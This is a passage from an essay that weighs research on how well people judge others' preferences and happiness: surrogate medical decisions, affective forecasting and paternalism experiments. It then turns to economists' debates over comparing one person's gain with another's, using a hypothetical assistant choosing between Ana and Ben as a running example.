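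We can therefore help someone break a habit without knowing what her ideal life would be. Most American states already let people who want to stop gambling sign up to be excluded from it. An assistant could similarly let Ana list the habits she wants help with, and let her decide what to do with the evening.

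## How accurately people judge for others

An assistant can ask Ana which habits she wants help with, but doctors can't ask an unconscious patient whether she wants a ventilator, so they usually ask a relative. Researchers have tested how well relatives guess what patients would want, and how well people guess a partner's taste in furniture or an acquaintance's happiness. The results matter for Mises's claim about other people's happiness, because his account of action doesn't show that people's valuations are hidden from others.

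Most of these studies test whether an outsider can predict what a person would choose, or how happy she is or will be. Hardly any test whether an outsider can tell which of two people would gain more.

### Relatives choosing for patients

A relative who decides for a patient should normally choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. Nobody can directly check how well the relative predicts that choice, because an unconscious patient can't say what he wants. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that most researchers therefore use imaginary cases. They might ask a patient which treatments he would want if a stroke left him in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and then ask the relative to guess his answers.

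In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies of this kind, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who would decide for them), and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and that discussing treatment beforehand did not significantly improve accuracy.

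Average agreement is similar in research on what people would want if they could no longer think clearly. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, reports median agreement of 71% between surrogates and patients, with a range of 33% to 100%. Two of the studies it covers suggest that conversation helps. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were noticeably more accurate. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, listening to the patient talk about her values with a researcher improved surrogates' accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) interprets the evidence less favourably, arguing that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

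A score of 68% can also make surrogates look more perceptive than they are. If nearly all patients want a treatment, a surrogate who knows nothing about the patient will usually be right. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes an experiment in which 200 pairs considered four decisions about treating a stroke. We can compare the surrogates' scores with the scores from guessing the most common answer for every patient.

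| Decision | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Clinical trial that adapts to its results or the drug | 49% | 58% |

The surrogates did worse than the crude rule every time. In the first decision, five patients refused the drug, and the surrogates correctly identified only one of them. Researchers correct for chance agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In the first decision, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug, so they would agree 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95.1% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 96% of the time, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18. For the last decision, kappa was slightly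 below zero.

These patients were choosing between unfamiliar medical options, which relatives would have had little reason to discuss. The crude rule also works only if someone knows the most common answer, although a survey could find it. Still, the experiment suggests that much of surrogates' accuracy may come from knowing what people in general want.

Some errors may stem more from surrogates' goals than from what they know about the patient. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates said they focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences, and a review in which relatives predicted better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgement. The surrogates in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should respect their partner's wishes, but they could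 not entirely set aside their own.

### Partners' tastes and presents

Projection, or judging what someone else wants from what one wants oneself, can make predictions more accurate. In a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch, married couples had so much in common that they would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had projected completely.

Suppose Ana and her husband agree about eight films out of ten. If he assumes that she always agrees with him, he predicts her opinion correctly for eight of them. If he thinks harder and tries to work out where she differs, he may correctly identify one of their two disagreements but wrongly expect two others, and so get only seven right.

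Living with someone can also make it harder to learn from mistakes in predicting what they like. In an experiment published in 2006, Davy Lerouge and Luk Warlop asked members of couples to predict their partner's or a stranger's attitudes to bedroom furniture, and gave them feedback. People used the feedback less when predicting for their partner, apparently because they relied on what they already believed about the partner. Like Hoch's study, this one tested predictions of preferences. What people believe about their partners may still be useful for more important things than choosing furniture.

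Economists have used presents to measure such mistakes in money. For *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (1993), Joel Waldfogel asked Yale students what their Christmas presents had cost and how much they valued them, leaving out sentimental value. He reported that they valued the presents at between a tenth and a third less than the price. Presents from friends and partners lost the least value, and those from aunts, uncles and grandparents lost more. This suggests that knowing a person well helps, despite the furniture experiment. But Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed a different group in 1996 and found that people valued their presents, on average, at more than the price.

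The surveys disagree partly because their answers depend on who is asked and how the questions are worded. They also measure willingness to pay, which is a poor guide to enjoyment when the present is new to the recipient. If Ana's aunt pays $40 for a theatre ticket that Ana would have bought for $30, Waldfogel's method records a loss of $10. But if Ana has never been to the theatre, her $30 is based on a guess about how much she would enjoy it, and her aunt may be able to guess better.

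### Imagining the other person's point of view

The usual advice for understanding someone is to put yourself in that person's shoes. Before testing this advice in *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described their experiments to 336 people online. About 68% expected participants who received the advice to judge more accurately, and 16% expected them to do worse.

Across 25 experiments, participants tried to recognise emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, detect lies, and predict their spouse's opinions and favourite activities. Some were told to imagine being the other person, and the others were not. The instruction had no consistent benefit. If anything, those who followed it were less accurate overall, and sometimes they were more confident.

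The instruction made people rely less on their own views, but what they used instead was no more accurate. Eyal and colleagues point out that earlier studies had often missed this by choosing cases in which people were known to disagree, such as Republicans and Democrats on a divisive issue. In such cases, any move away from one's own opinion is likely to improve a guess, even for someone who has learned nothing about the other side.

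In the last experiment, people judged more accurately after talking to the other person, but not after imagining that person's point of view. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people read one another's minds, also recommends asking people over inferring. This seems at odds with the finding that earlier conversations about treatment do little to help surrogates. A likely explanation is that a couple can talk about dying without mentioning ventilators, whereas a conversation just before a test can cover the test's questions.

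These experiments compare people told to imagine another person's view with people who judged in their usual way and may already have been imagining it, so the results don't show that imagination is useless. But they do show that a friend who wants to know whether Ana would enjoy an evening of guitar should ask her before he spends long imagining himself as her.

### Judging how happy someone is

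Researchers test whether acquaintances can tell how happy someone is by comparing the acquaintances' ratings with the person's own. Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack combined 44 samples of this kind in a 2009 review and found an average correlation of 0.42. If the ratings follow bell curves, acquaintances would put two randomly chosen people in the same order as the people's own ratings about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

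Acquaintances' ratings agreed more closely with people's own ratings for happiness and life satisfaction than for particular moods, and agreement was higher when several acquaintances rated the same person. Even an ideal observer's ratings would not correlate perfectly with people's own, because people's answers to such questions vary from one occasion to the next. Acquaintances therefore know something about how Ana's life is going, but not enough to be confident about small differences.

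People seem to do worse when judging a kind of life they have never lived. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) studied 49 patients with kidney failure, who spent hours each week connected to a dialysis machine, and 49 healthy people of similar age and background. For a week, both groups reported their mood whenever a handheld computer prompted them. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to be in a much worse mood than the patients reported.

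With 49 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and the two groups may have meant different things by their answers. People also don't adapt to everything. Richard Lucas found in a 2007 analysis of German and British surveys that people who became disabled reported lasting drops in life satisfaction. So a healthy person may be right that a disability would make someone less happy but still greatly overestimate how much. This can affect treatment decisions if a doctor or relative is judging whether the patient's life would be worth living.

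### Errors about one's own feelings

To assess Mises's claim, we need to know whether Ana is better than her friend at predicting what will make Ana happy.

People make systematic mistakes when they predict their own feelings. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe studies in which students overestimated how happy they would be if assigned to a good dormitory, and how unhappy if assigned to a bad one. People also overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a relationship ended, as did academics predicting how they would feel five years after failing to get tenure (a permanent post). In these cases, people correctly predicted whether an event would be good or bad for them, but overestimated how much it would affect them.

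Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Why the brain talks to itself*, attribute such errors to how people make forecasts. People imagine an event, react emotionally to what they imagine, and use that reaction to predict how they will feel. If Ana imagines playing a song well, she will feel pleased and predict that she will enjoy the evening. If she instead spends twenty minutes tuning and can't reach a chord, her forecast will be wrong even though she knows her own tastes well.

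Researchers dispute the size of these errors. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that the way researchers asked questions had created some of them. Someone who is asked how she will feel after an election may take this to mean how she will feel about the result. When researchers later ask how she feels in general, her answer may reflect things unrelated to the election. Her forecast then looks exaggerated because she has answered two different questions.

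### When a stranger's report is better

In 2009, Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues tested whether people could predict their feelings better from another person's experience than from their own imagination. In the first experiment, female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute "speed date" with a male student. According to Time, some saw his photograph and a profile that included his height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with the same man.

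After the dates, the researchers compared the women's predictions with their actual ratings. The women who had seen only the stranger's number made errors about half as large as the other women's, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. The experiment included 33 women and eight men, and the comparison covered 25 forecasts, so the exact figure is uncertain. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation, gave a similar result. In both experiments, participants mistakenly believed that a description of the event would be more useful than another student's reaction to it.

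In a report to the National Science Foundation, the investigators said they had repeated the finding with Koreans. They also found that people expected a friend's report to be more useful than a stranger's, but the two were equally useful.

Gilbert's explanation in Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) is that people like much the same things. Suppose Ana's forecasts of how much she will enjoy something are typically wrong by 20 points out of 100. She should trust Ben's report over her own forecast if their enjoyment of the same thing usually differs by 10 points, but not if it differs by 30.

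The MovieLens members, who predicted their own film ratings better than the trained recommenders, were in the second position. They had years of experience with films and could choose what to guess about, and tastes in film vary widely. The women in the speed-dating experiment knew only a few facts about a man they had never met. Ana's case is closer to the film one, because she has already spent hundreds of evenings on the app and knows how they feel. But if she has never taken a guitar lesson, someone who has just finished the beginners' course could tell her something useful.

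This counts against Mises if his claim is about knowledge. A woman who had just met the man could predict how much the next woman would enjoy meeting him better than the next woman could from his photograph and profile, and she didn't need to know anything about the next woman's character. But the researchers still decided who was right by asking the next woman how much she had enjoyed herself. So an outsider can predict a person's enjoyment more accurately than that person can, even when the person's own report is the test of accuracy.

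### What counts as a correct answer

Researchers who study surrogates score a prediction against the patient's answer to a hypothetical case, and those who study happiness score it against the person's own rating. Both choices are sensible, but both depend on the assumption that the person's own answer is the right one.

A healthy man may say that he would refuse dialysis because he imagines being miserable. His daughter, who has worked with dialysis patients, may guess that he would accept it. Researchers would count her guess as wrong because it differs from his answer. If he later needs dialysis, tries it and is glad to be alive, she will have predicted his eventual preference better than he did. The 68% score therefore measures agreement with what patients say beforehand, which may differ from what they would want at the time.

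For the same reason, the experiments can't show that a person is wrong about what is good for her. A hedonist will accept Ana's ratings of her evenings as good evidence of her welfare, but an objective list theorist could still ask whether the evenings are good for her, even if her friend predicted those ratings perfectly. No score on such a test would entitle the friend to overrule her, either. But if he could predict her choices 99 times out of 100, he would have a good reason to choose what he predicts she would choose when she can't be reached.

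Poor scores such as the 68% figure are therefore relevant to Mises's claim that outsiders don't know enough, but they don't support his claim that the person's own valuations are the only standard.

### Choosing for a stranger

People who decide for others don't always try to predict what those others want. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) studied what people do when they are free to interfere. They had 303 participants in Cologne, called choice architects, decide which options a stranger, called the chooser, could have. In one round, the options were €15 in six months, €2 today with €9 in six months, or €4 today with €2 in six months. The architects could remove one or two options, advise against any of them, or write the chooser a message. Their own pay didn't depend on what the chooser received.

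The researchers also made sure that removing an option couldn't spare choosers temptation. Choosers ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the highest-ranked one the architect had left in.

Architects removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% and the most patient one 5%. When they removed an option, they said 65% of the time that having fewer options was better for the chooser and 26% of the time that it was worse. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." About 38% of architects never removed an option in the main rounds.

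The architects seem to have disapproved of impatience in general. Economists who favour such restrictions often say that people give too much weight to what they can have immediately. If this had been the architects' concern, they should have restricted choosers less when the researchers postponed every payment by a week. They correctly expected choosers to be more patient in that case, but restricted them just as much.

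The experiment mainly examined how the architects decided what was good for someone else. Ambuehl and colleagues distinguish between projecting one's mistakes and projecting one's ideals. Suppose Ben watches videos every night. If he thinks he watches too many and assumes that Ana makes the same mistake, he may block her video app while still using his own. If he thinks the way he lives is right, he will let her watch videos too and block the things he avoids. People who project their mistakes should therefore be stricter with others about the things they do themselves than people who project their ideals.

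The architects projected their own ideals onto the choosers. Among architects who interfered at least once, the most patient set the limit on what a chooser could take immediately about €1 lower than the least patient did, when the largest possible difference was €5. This probably wasn't just an effort to appear consistent, because the researchers had measured the architects' own patience online several days earlier, using choices that were hard to compare with the later ones.

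The architects also wrongly assumed that other people would choose as they did. The least patient architects expected people who chose freely to take about €1.30 more right away than the most patient expected. As a result, patient architects were stricter than they realised, which was a mistake by their own aims. Among the most patient quarter of those who interfered, 29.5% underestimated how often their restriction would stop someone from getting what he wanted, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

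The sums were small, and the architects knew almost nothing about the choosers. Someone with no other evidence about a stranger can reasonably use his own tastes as a clue. But the same pattern appeared in the architects' opinions about real policies. For example, those who drank less were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country, where they wouldn't have to pay them.

### What difference knowledge makes

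What someone prefers can depend on how much he knows. In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) asked whether people interfere less with someone who understands what he is choosing. Choosers faced a safe sum and a lottery that paid €1 more on average but paid nothing 20% of the time. The architects, who knew the odds, could either let the chooser decide or impose one of the options on him.

In the first experiment, with 300 students, the chooser either had seen between 0 and 1,000 practice draws of the lottery or knew the exact odds. The architects interfered less often when he knew more. In the second, with 600 students, 22% of architects interfered when the chooser knew nothing about the odds and about 8% when he knew them exactly. When architects could tell the chooser the odds, about 80% did so. Grossmann estimates that about 3% deliberately kept a chooser ignorant and then decided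 for him.

So most of these people behaved much as John Stuart Mill recommended in *On Liberty*. Mill thought that if there is no time to warn someone about an unsafe bridge, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if there is only a risk that he will fall, and he knows it, we should let him cross.

Mill's reasoning also implies that if we do interfere, we should give the person what he would have chosen with full information. Grossmann tested this by telling architects which option the chooser preferred when he knew the odds. Those who interfered took this into account, but they seemed to give their own preference a similar weight. His model scores each option from 0 to 1, with a share φ of the score depending on the architect's preference and the rest on the chooser's. On Mill's view φ should be 0, but Grossmann estimated it at 0.43 (95% confidence interval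 0.22 to 0.64). If the architect prefers the safe sum and the chooser prefers the lottery, the safe sum scores 0.43 and the lottery 0.57, so the architect is only slightly more likely to choose the lottery than the safe sum.

Another result doesn't fit the model. In 23 cases, the architect preferred the lottery, knew that the chooser preferred it too, and decided to interfere anyway. In 11 of these cases, the architect imposed the safe sum, which neither preferred. Grossmann suggests that people may regard some options as more respectable, or may feel guilty if they impose a gamble and the other person loses. The sample of 23 cases is too small to put much weight on the exact share.

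### Mises's two alternatives

The experiments on projection support much of Mises's view that a critic either imagines himself in the other person's place or says how he would like that person to live. Many people who restrict others seem to start from what they would choose themselves. The experiments are less informative about people who want others to live in a way that suits them, because the architects had nothing to gain and would never meet the choosers. In contrast, a husband who thinks his wife would be happier staying at home knows her and may benefit if she does.

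But the architects also used information about what the other person wanted. In some rounds, Ambuehl and colleagues told them that the chooser described himself as impatient. Architects were stricter with him if he said he often regretted his decisions than if he said he was happy with them. They were more lenient with a patient chooser who regretted his patience than with one who was content. Architects who consulted only their own values would have had no reason to treat these people differently.

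Mises's two alternatives therefore describe a common bias in these judgements but leave out part of what people do. A friend who practises the guitar every day is probably too quick to think that Ana should as well. If she tells him that she regrets her evenings on the app, he has a reason to encourage her based on her own standard, though his enthusiasm for the guitar will probably still influence him.

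People who don't restrict others' choices don't necessarily understand them better. When every architect had to pick one option for the chooser, those who had never removed an option projected their own patience about as strongly as the others. They had the same opinions about what was good for a stranger but had been unwilling to impose them.

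## Comparing one person's gain with another's

To give the spare theatre ticket to whoever would gain more, the assistant has to compare Ana's gain with Ben's, and their choices about their own evenings don't show how the two compare. Since the 1930s, many economists have held that nobody can make this comparison scientifically, and a few have held that it is meaningless.

### Jevons and Robbins

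The English economist W. S. Jevons thought of a person's mind as a balance that weighs that person's own pleasures against one another. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), he wrote that he could see no way of weighing a feeling in one mind against a feeling in another. For all we know, one person may be a thousand times as sensitive as someone else. If the ratio were the same "in all directions", we could never discover the difference. Every pleasure and pain would be a thousand times as strong for the more sensitive person, so the extra sensitivity would not change her choices.

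Jevons didn't think economics suffered from this. To explain why a baker sells Ana a loaf, we need to know only that she prefers the loaf to her money and he prefers the money to the loaf. But in the same chapter he accepted the utilitarian view that acts are right or wrong according to their effect on human happiness. Most acts that matter politically help some people and hurt others, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge them this way without comparing different people's feelings.

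Bentham wrote that we might as well "add 20 apples to 20 pears" as add one man's happiness to another's (quoted in Binmore, 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*). He still thought people had to allow the addition, because political reasoning could not proceed without it.

By the 1930s, most English economists accepted an argument for redistribution that depends on comparing one person's gain with another's. Robbins set it out in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932, revised 1935). The more income a person has, the less that person values an extra pound. So an extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor man, and moving it from the rich man to the poor man increases total satisfaction, provided that production doesn't suffer.

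Robbins accepted that a person values each extra dollar less as they get richer, but not that a richer person must therefore value it less than a poorer one. Suppose an extra $100 adds 8 to Ana's satisfaction when she earns $20,000, and would add only 2 if she earned $100,000. Ben earns $100,000. If he is like Ana, taking $100 from him and giving it to her lowers his satisfaction by about 2 and raises the total by 6. If he gets ten times as much satisfaction from money as she would at every income, the transfer lowers his satisfaction by 20 and the total by 12. In both cases, he values each extra dollar less as he gets richer.

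Robbins contrasted this with a dispute about what one person prefers. We can settle whether someone prefers bread to wine by asking him or watching what he buys. But if we disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000, each man may claim to be the more satisfied, and nothing they do will show who is right. Robbins added that testing their blood would not measure their satisfaction.

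In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, Robbins described how he had come to this view. He had started out as a utilitarian, but then he read a story, he thought in the works of the legal historian Henry Maine, about an official in India who tried to explain Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that they couldn't be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he realised that he couldn't prove him wrong in the way he could settle other disputes.

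### Unscientific but not meaningless

Robbins accepted comparisons between people, but asked economists to state openly the assumption behind them. They could say that if people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, a transfer to the poor increases social welfare. He thought that Western democracies by convention treat citizens as equally capable of satisfaction, and that societies which assume anything else are unstable. He called his own attitude "provisional utilitarianism" and said that calculations which don't treat people as equals are in most cases "morally revolting". Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes Robbins's 1938 reply at length to correct the common belief that he wanted to ban comparisons from discussions of policy.

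The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 2002 that Robbins had persuaded economists that comparing one person's gain with another's is "meaningless". Putnam thought a democratic public could still agree that $1,000 matters more to someone close to starving than to Bill Gates. Robbins believed much the same, as Mises Wire points out, but his followers were often stricter. Ng describes most economists as accepting, on Robbins's authority, that every mind is totally inscrutable to others.

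Robbins's position is weak where he infers that a comparison must be normative because we can't test it. A normative claim is a judgement about what is valuable or what people ought to do. The Brahmin's claim, even if it may be impossible to check, was about how much happiness two people can feel. Robbins himself insisted that even proof that a policy increased total satisfaction wouldn't show that a government ought to adopt it. If so, the comparison seems to be a factual claim, and the value judgement comes afterwards, when somebody decides that the larger total matters.

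He also took the fact that people make different assumptions in different times and places as evidence that the assumptions are conventions. But this variety doesn't show that they are, because people have also made very different assumptions about the age of the earth, which is a matter of fact.

Some of Robbins's contemporaries thought he had set the standard of proof too high. The economist Lindley Fraser replied in 1932 that all dealings between people involve this kind of uncertainty, and that a social science can't expect to avoid it. Terence Hutchison suggested in 1938 that economists could define a comparison by how strongly people visibly react to things. This would make comparisons testable, but Robbins's remark about blood still applies, because someone would have to show that a stronger reaction means greater satisfaction.

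Rothbard thought that Robbins had conceded too much. Someone who assumes that Ana and Ben have an "equal capacity for satisfaction" must be able to say what the two have equal amounts of. Since Rothbard believed that satisfaction has no unit, he concluded that the phrase is meaningless. On this view, we can neither prove equal capacity as a fact nor adopt it as an ethical assumption.

Jevons supplies an answer to this. He granted that we can hardly imagine a unit of pleasure, but said that units only make comparison easier, and that "if we can compare the quantities directly, we do not need the units". He was writing about pleasures in one mind, but the point applies more generally, since two children can find out which of them is taller without a unit of length, by standing back to back. The lack of a unit therefore doesn't make "equal capacity" meaningless. Rothbard would also need to show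 that one person's satisfaction cannot, even in principle, be greater than another's, and this doesn't follow from the fact that nobody has found a unit for it.

### The ticket in numbers

Suppose the ticket would raise Ana from 2 to 6 on a scale built from her choices, and Ben from 3 to 5 on a scale built from his. One rule is to maximise the total. Another is to make whoever ends up worse off as well off as possible. Ana gets the ticket under both rules.

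| Scales | Total if Ana goes | Total if Ben goes | Lower score if Ana goes | Lower score if Ben goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Ana 2 to 6, Ben 3 to 5) | **9** | 7 | **3** | 2 |
| Ben's numbers multiplied by 3 (Ben 9 to 15) | 15 | **17** | **6** | 2 |
| 10 added to Ana's numbers (Ana 12 to 16) | **19** | 17 | 3 | **5** |

If we multiply Ben's numbers by 3, the total favours him, although he and Ana would still make the same choices. If we instead add 10 to Ana's numbers, the total still favours her, but the rule about the worse-off person now favours Ben. The two rules therefore need different information about how the scales relate.

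| Rule | Changes to the numbers that never alter its verdict | What the scales must share |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off | Any change that keeps each person's own order, even a different one for each person | Nothing |
| Make the total as large as possible | Adding a different amount to each person's numbers, and multiplying everybody's by the same positive number | The size of a point |
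| Make the worst-off person as well off as possible | Any change that keeps the order, if we apply the same one to everybody | The meaning of each level |

In the original numbers, Ana starts below Ben and would end up above him, so her gain covers all of his and more at each end. If we can trust the levels, her gain is larger however we stretch the shared scale. In other cases, stretching the scale can change whose gain is larger. If the ticket took Ben from 7 to 10, Ana's gain would be 4 and his would be 3. But if we squared everyone's numbers, her gain would be 36 − 4 = 32 and his would be 100 − 49 = 51.

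Multiplying Ben's numbers by 3 can be read as a change of unit, like giving his height in inches instead of feet. Each new point is then worth a third of an old one, and anyone who knew how many of Ana's points an old one was worth could convert the new numbers and still choose Ana. On this reading, the table shows only that scales built separately from two people's choices don't include a rate for converting one into the other, though such a rate may still exist.

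Jevons had the other meaning in mind. Ben may feel everything three times as strongly as we supposed, without his choices revealing it. That would be a fact about Ben and a reason to give him the ticket. Jacob Nebel's *Ethics without Numbers* (2024) develops a formal theory that distinguishes the two meanings. It replaces the numbers in the usual theory with the levels of well-being they are supposed to represent, so that a real change in someone's well-being no longer looks the same as a change of unit.

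### What remains without comparisons

The rule that needs no shared scale, the Pareto principle, is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, quote his reply to Herbert Spencer's argument that people enjoy life more if they attend to the enjoyment of others. Pareto imagined a man who has tried giving half his chicken to a neighbour and enjoys eating the whole chicken more. He wrote that we may call the man wicked, but we can't prove to him that he feels something he doesn't.

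We can't use the Pareto principle to choose between Ana and Ben, or to condemn much worse behaviour. Economists call a situation "Pareto-optimal" if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970 that letting the emperor Nero burn Rome was Pareto-optimal if saving the city would have made him worse off.

In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to judge changes that help some people and hurt others without comparing anybody's satisfaction. Under their compensation test, a change is an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. Suppose Ana has the ticket and would sell it for $30, while Ben would pay $50. Taking it from her and giving it to him passes the test, because he could pay her $40 and both would be better off.

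If Ben does pay Ana, the change already counts as an improvement under the Pareto principle. The test makes a difference only when he doesn't pay, and then Ana loses the ticket without compensation. Kaldor left it to politicians to decide whether losers should be paid. Ben may also have offered $50 only because he is rich and hardly notices the money, in which case his wealth gives him an advantage under the test. Ian Little objected in 1950 that recommending a change because it passes the test is a value judgement, which Kaldor and Hicks had hoped to avoid.

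The test can also give contradictory results, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose Ana and Ben would each rather have one theatre ticket and one concert ticket than two tickets of the same kind, and would rather have two of the same kind than only one ticket.

- In situation A, Ana has two theatre tickets and Ben has one concert ticket.
- In situation B, Ana has one theatre ticket and Ben has two concert tickets.

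Moving from A to B passes the test, because Ben could then give Ana one of his concert tickets, leaving her with one of each and himself with one concert ticket, as in A. But moving back from B to A also passes, because Ana could then give Ben one of her theatre tickets, leaving him with one of each and herself with one theatre ticket, as in B. By this test, then, each situation is an improvement on the other. Economists revised the test in several ways, but Paul Samuelson showed in 1950 that it could rank policies only in special cases.

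Robbins thought most of the work on compensation was wasted effort. Mongin (2018) argues that Robbins's separation of economics from ethics clashed with the basic assumptions of this whole school of welfare economics, although its members had set out to meet his objections. This seems right even for the Pareto principle, because calling a change an improvement when somebody gains and nobody loses amounts to recommending it, and Robbins held that making recommendations is not part of any science.

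Voting is another way to decide without comparing gains. Suppose Ana, Ben and their friend Carla are planning an evening together.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Theatre | Cinema | Concert |
| Ben | Cinema | Concert | Theatre |
| Carla | Concert | Theatre | Cinema |

A group of three people may prefer the theatre to the cinema, the cinema to the concert, and the concert to the theatre, by two votes to one in each case. Majority voting then gives no best option. Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1951. He considered methods that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking without circles, whatever the individual rankings are. No such method can meet three conditions at once: it follows everyone's preference when they all agree, it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and it doesn't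 let one person's preferences prevail every time.

Arrow's impossibility result arises partly from missing information. Arrow thought comparisons between people have no meaning, so the methods he considered use only each person's ranking of the options. Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if a method also uses the sizes of each person's gains, as long as everyone's scale keeps its own zero and unit. Comparing people does help, because a method can add up their gains if their scales share a unit, and can give priority to the worst-off if their levels are comparable.

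Another option is to give up one of Arrow's conditions. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for bargaining that chooses the outcome with the largest product of people's gains. If Ana gets the ticket with probability *p*, her expected gain is 4*p* and Ben's is 2(1 − *p*). The product is 8*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. If we multiply Ben's numbers by 3, the product becomes 24*p*(1 − *p*), which is still largest when *p* is one half.

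Under Nash's rule, Ana and Ben should therefore toss a coin, and no rescaling can change that. But the result would be the same even if Ben had dreamed of seeing this play all his life and Ana had only a slight wish to get out of the house. The rule may be a fair way to settle a dispute between people with equal claims, but it doesn't show who would gain more.

### Changing places

People who never read economics compare their own gains with other people's all the time, for instance when they give up a seat on a bus. Levy and Peart note that the economist P. H. Wicksteed shared Jevons's doubts about whether such comparisons are scientific, but that the people in his economic theory make them without difficulty. In 1881, F. Y. Edgeworth described a sympathetic person as someone who tries to maximise her own utility plus another person's utility multiplied by a "coefficient of effective sympathy".

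We can't infer from such generosity how two people's gains compare. With the original numbers, Ana would give Ben the ticket if her coefficient were above 2, because his gain of 2 would then count for more than her gain of 4. If we multiply his numbers by 3, her coefficient only has to be above two thirds. When she gives him the ticket, we learn only that his gain multiplied by her concern for him is greater than her own gain. She may think he will love the play, or she may be very fond of him.

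John Harsanyi proposed a way to separate the two. An observer who wants to compare Ana and Ben should imagine being each of them in turn, with that person's tastes, circumstances and evening, and ask which he would rather be. Suppose he can put both lives on one scale, and that scale matches the original numbers. If he also imagines an equal chance of being either person, his expected utility is (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5 when Ana has the ticket and (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 when Ben has it. An impartial observer would then give the ticket to Ana, and in general he would choose whatever makes total utility largest.

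One objection is that different observers may want to be different people. A lover of the theatre might rather be Ana whatever happens to Ben. Harsanyi replied that the observer must set aside his own tastes, and can do so because people share a basic psychology. Ana and Ben want different things because of differences in their biology, upbringing and experience. If we call these causes *R*, and someone's situation *x*, then one function *V*(*x*, *R*) gives everybody's utility. Ben would feel as Ana does if he had her *R*. Any two observers who knew enough psychology would therefore calculate the same gains for Ana and Ben.

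John Broome objected in 1993 that a cause of someone's preferences isn't one of the things she has preferences about. A complete psychology might predict that anyone with Ana's upbringing will rank the theatre above videos, and that anyone with Ben's will do the same. Each prediction is only about how people with the same upbringing rank the options, so we can't tell from either whether the theatre does more for people with Ana's upbringing than for people with Ben's. We could multiply *V* by 3 for everyone with Ben's upbringing and predict the same choices, so the problem from the table comes back.

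Harsanyi had another argument that survives this objection better. He held that if two people behave alike in every way we can observe, it is bad scientific method to suppose that they differ in some hidden way. If Ben and Ana behave alike, nobody has a reason to believe that Ben feels everything three times as strongly as Ana. By this argument, the Brahmin's claim fails because he had no evidence that untouchables feel less.

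This is persuasive as a starting assumption, and it explains why most of us find Jevons's thousandfold difference absurd. But it helps little with Ana and Ben if they behave differently. If he laughs and cries at plays while she sits still, he may feel more, or he may just show it more. The experiments by Eyal and colleagues also give little reason to trust judgements made by imagining yourself in someone else's place, and they tested judgements that the other person could confirm or correct. Nobody can correct a comparison of two other people's gains in this way.

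### Nero and rough comparisons

Sen thought we could compare people's gains and losses roughly, even if we couldn't compare them exactly. His example was Nero, who is supposed to have played his fiddle with delight while Rome burned. Most of us would say that the fire reduced the total welfare of Romans. To say this, we need to be able to make some comparison between people, because otherwise we could multiply Nero's pleasure by a number large enough to outweigh everyone else's suffering. But we don't need to know exactly how many units of another Roman's misery equal one unit of Nero's joy.

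Suppose Nero gains 100 points from the fire in Rome and 10,000 other Romans lose 10 points each, for a total loss of 100,000. The fire increases the total only if one of Nero's points is worth more than 1,000 of anyone else's. We may be unsure what his points are worth and still be certain that they aren't worth that much. Sen called this partial comparability. The observer chooses a range of exchange rates he considers possible, and says that the total has gone up or down only if that is true at every rate in the range.

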